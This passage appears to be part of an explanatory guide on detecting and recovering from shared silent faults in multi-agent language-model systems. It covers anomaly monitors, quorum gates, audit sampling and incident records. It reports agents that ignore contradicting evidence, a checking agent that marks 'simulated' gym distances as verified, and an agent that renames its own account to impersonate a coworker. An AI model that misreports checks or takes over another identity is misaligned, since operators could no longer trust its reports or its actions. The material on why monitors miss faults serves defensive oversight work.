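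Monitoring software can watch for such changes with little overhead, but it often misses incorrect content. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes monitors trained on normal runs to detect unusual patterns in an agent's actions, outputs and uncertainty. They caught only 28% of corrupted content. Adding a signal based on the content raised this to 59%, but the signal did not help in systems where the corruption left the text of the tool's result unchanged. An operator can test a monitor by comparing runs on the same input with and without a planted fault, as *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does in a collection of 275 runs.

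If another source contradicts the agents, that is probably the best sign of a silent fault that affects all of them. The operator can choose this source before the run and prevent the agents from accessing it. In the vote on deleting an old function, the source could be the billing servers' own request log. If the agents report no calls to the function and the log shows some, the operator should stop the deletion before working out which is wrong.

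### Evidence that the agents had but did not use

Sometimes the agents' own records already contain evidence that contradicts the error. In a November 2026 study of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, Wang, Wen and colleagues found such evidence, recorded before the failure, in 68 runs (72%). In 41 of these, an agent had received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. No agent acted on the evidence in these 60 runs, which make up 88% of the 68. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

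In 29 runs, an agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem, but none of the responses fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed their next action but still relied on the false belief, so they soon got stuck again.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The remaining runs had errors in state that several agents shared, which restoring one agent would not have corrected.

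Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, with a separate copy reading each run in full. A program checked that the annotations followed the required format, and each claim about a step had to point to a place in the record. For 88 of the runs, the researchers compared the step where Claude located the original error with the step that people had labelled as the decisive mistake. The two steps were at most one apart in 59% of these runs. Claude's step came later in 11 runs, which the researchers checked by hand.

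These checks mainly concern where the error began. No person independently judged whether the agents had ignored evidence or whether restoring their state would have worked, so the figures of 72%, 88% and 35 runs could all change under human review. The study also covered only failures. Agents in successful runs may ignore just as much evidence without harm, in which case an alarm based on ignored evidence would often be false. Most of the runs came from teams that divided up a task, not from parallel attempts with a known shared fault.

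Having a separate judge look for evidence that the agents left out of their answer is still a sensible suggestion. Claude estimated that such a judge could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but nobody reran the tasks with one. The judge in the rumour experiment also had the original material, and the system still accepted many of the rumours.

### A gate that checks what the voters relied on

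An alarm may come too late for an action such as deleting a database. A gate is a check that an approved action must pass before it takes effect. He and Yu propose one called the Dependency-Aware Quorum Controller, which works in four steps:

1. It collects the vote. If the voters reject the action, nothing happens.
2. If they approve it, the controller uses the log to work out which sources each voter relied on.
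3. It calculates the vote's structural epistemic cut from those sources and the list of possible faults.
4. It allows the action only if there were enough voters and the cut meets a minimum set by the operator.

Suppose the five coding agents vote unanimously to delete the function, and the operator requires a cut of 2. Three of the agents relied on the usage monitor, and three votes are enough to approve the deletion, so the cut is 1 and the controller blocks it. The controller would do this even if the monitor were working perfectly, because it checks whether a single fault could have produced the approval, not whether a fault occurred. It therefore also delays some good actions.

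After a refusal, the operator can either replace some of the agents or their sources and hold a new vote, or ask a person to decide. Adding agents to the old vote without raising the threshold cannot help, as explained earlier.

The controller is only as reliable as its log and its list of possible faults. The situation may also change between the vote and the action. He and Yu have tested the method only in simulation, and their benchmark for real models has no published results yet.

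### A gate that checks the evidence itself

In the provenance-isolated quorum, which He and Yu also proposed in November 2026, language models can suggest explanations and actions, but a fixed program decides whether the evidence is good enough.

One example is a database with a main server and two replicas, where the main server stops answering queries. If it has crashed, a replica should take over. But if it is still running behind a broken network link, a takeover could leave two main servers accepting conflicting changes, so the program makes three checks before it lets a replica take over.

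Detection starts with counting independent sources of evidence that the main server is down. This example requires three sources that cannot fail together: the query path, a separate management connection, and the service that records which server is in charge. If five agents all cite the same failed query, they count as one source.

The program also keeps a list of possible explanations and approves the action only if it is safe under every explanation that the evidence has not ruled out. It again needs three independent sources to rule one out. While the broken link remains possible, it will not approve a takeover. Instead, it runs more read-only checks or passes the decision to a person.

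Finally, it checks that the approval is still valid when the action takes effect. Suppose a system has used 3 of its 10 units of capacity, and two agents each get approval to reserve 4 more. Either reservation would fit alone, but together they would bring the total to 11. The final check allows one reservation and makes the other agent start again.

All three checks rely on information that people must supply. The list of explanations must include the true one, the rules must be sound, and the map of which sources can fail together must be accurate. The number of faulty sources must not exceed what the operator has allowed for, and every change must go through the gate.

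He and Yu tested the proposal with live models on 36 incidents, repeating each one 15 times across three arrangements of agents. The gate allowed no unsafe actions in the 465 runs that met the assumptions, but it allowed 47 in the 75 runs where they had deliberately broken an assumption. It let the agents fix the problem in 133 of the 135 runs that called for action. An earlier version had blocked every unsafe action, but it had also stopped the agents from acting in all 19 incidents where they should have.

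The gate's rules can themselves become a common cause of failure. In one of He and Yu's tests with an unsound rule, the model hesitated to use it, and the gate allowed no unsafe action in 20 runs. When the program filled in missing steps by applying the rules automatically, the gate allowed the unsafe action in all 20 runs. An operator should therefore audit the gate's rules and map as carefully as a shared test suite.

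He and Yu also ran a limited trial of the proposal on real database software, using a PostgreSQL cluster in containers on one virtual machine. In four supervised trials, they stopped the main server, and the gate approved a takeover after the model had submitted evidence from all three sources. When they broke the network link instead, the gate did not approve a takeover. However, in every trial the cluster's own software prevented two main servers from running at once, and an ordinary program using the same three signals would have made the same takeovers. The containers also shared an operating-system kernel, so the trial could not test separate machines. He and Yu wrote and labelled all the incidents in their benchmarks, so the proposal still needs independent testing.

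### How many tasks to audit

Some silent faults will trigger no alarm, so the operator should also audit a random sample of tasks. If a fault is present in a fraction f of tasks, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks include none with the fault is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault is present in 5% of tasks, the chance that an audit includes no affected tasks is 5.1% with 58 tasks and 4.8% with 59. An audit of 59 tasks therefore has at least a 95% chance of finding one or more cases, provided that it uses separate evidence and detects the fault in every affected task it checks.

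Real audits do miss some cases. If the audit recognises only a fraction d of them, f × d replaces f in the formula:

| Tasks with the fault | Sample if the audit never misses | Sample if it catches 80% | Sample if it catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

An auditor who checks the agents' work against the same stale index they used will miss every error it caused, however large the sample. The auditor needs a source that does not depend on the index.

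A clean audit of 59 tasks gives 95% confidence that the fault affects less than about 5% of tasks, but it does not prove that the fault is absent. If the audit finds one case, the 95% confidence interval for the share of affected tasks runs from about 0.04% to 9%, so the operator knows the fault exists but not how common it is.

The sample should cover the whole period and include tasks on which the agents agreed. A stale index may affect only one afternoon, and an audit of 59 tasks from the morning would miss it. The sample should also include what the agents rejected. Chang and Zhang give the example of three AI reviewers that choose 200 of 1,000 papers for human experts, who accept 120 of them. From the experts' decisions alone, an operator can't tell how many of the other 800 papers were good, so the reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the good papers. Checking 192 of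 the 800 would be enough to estimate the number of good papers missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. The required sample does not grow with the number of agents.

### Why another attempt does not help

The easiest response to a doubtful answer is to run the agents again. This can correct a random mistake or a fault that has already cleared, but not an error in a document that stays wrong. In as many as 22.2% of Kraishan's trials, an agent responded to an injected fault by calling one tool at least three times in a row. Repeating the call could work there because each fault affected only one call.

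In the example with the shared document, a second vote with the same wrong document fails 97.2% of the time, as often as the first. Repeating the vote until all three agents agree is even worse. In each round, all three repeat the document's error 72.9% of the time and all three get the right answer 0.1% of the time, so when they do agree, they are wrong about 99.9% of the time.

### The order of recovery

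Suppose the operator tests the usage monitor with a known call every Monday and Thursday. The test passes on Monday and fails on Thursday because the monitor has lost contact with the billing servers.

The operator should first stop merging the agents' answers and hold any approved deletions. This is quicker than investigating each agent, and it keeps further wrong answers from taking effect. The operator should also save the logs and a copy of the faulty data before changing anything, since a repair may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

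The operator next has to find everything the fault affected. The monitor could have failed at any time after Monday's test, so every count since then is suspect. The operator uses the provenance records to find the agents that read those counts, the summaries and stored notes based on them, and the votes and deletions that followed. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* recommends recording which pieces of evidence support each conclusion and which connections an agent added. With such a record, the operator can also find conclusions that rely on those counts without mentioning them.

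To repair the fault, the operator then reconnects the monitor or switches to the billing servers' request log, clears any saved copies of the old counts, and reruns the test that failed. Merging should stay off until the test passes, because otherwise the new attempts may read the same wrong count.

The operator can now rerun the affected tasks from a point before any agent read a suspect count. The latest saved state may be too recent, because it can already include the false belief that nobody uses the function. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error typically came about 18% of the way through, so a rerun may have to repeat most of the work. The operator also has to correct any plan or shared note that contains the error.

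Restoring the agents does not undo what they did to other systems. Wang et al. describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent would leave the account with the wrong name. In the example with the monitor, someone has to restore the deleted functions separately.

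Repeating an action can also do harm. If an agent sends a payment and the reply gets lost, the payment may still have gone through. A restarted agent may word the request differently when it tries again, so a system that blocks exact duplicates might not recognise the repeat. He and Yu therefore mark such an action as "unknown" and find out what happened before allowing another attempt, unless the receiving system can reliably recognise repeats.

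Finally, the operator records the event by cause. For this example, the record might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Root cause | The monitor lost contact with the billing servers |
| Coupling factor | Agents 1, 2 and 3 all used the monitor |
| Possible period | From Monday's successful test to the repair on Thursday |
| Votes exposed to a wrong count | 4 |
| Agents misled | All three in 3 votes, two in 1 vote |
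| Wrong results | 3 functions deleted |
| How the operator found it | A test call did not appear in the count |
| Repair | Reconnected the monitor and restored the functions |

The four votes belong in one record because they had one root cause, but the record should keep the result of each vote so that the operator can estimate beta or alpha factors. It should also include the agent that read a wrong count and was not misled. Without such cases, the operator would overestimate how often agents believe the monitor. The record should also have room for more than one cause. Here the monitor lost its connection and reported zero calls instead of an error. Fixing only the connection would leave the next loss of contact just as hard to notice.
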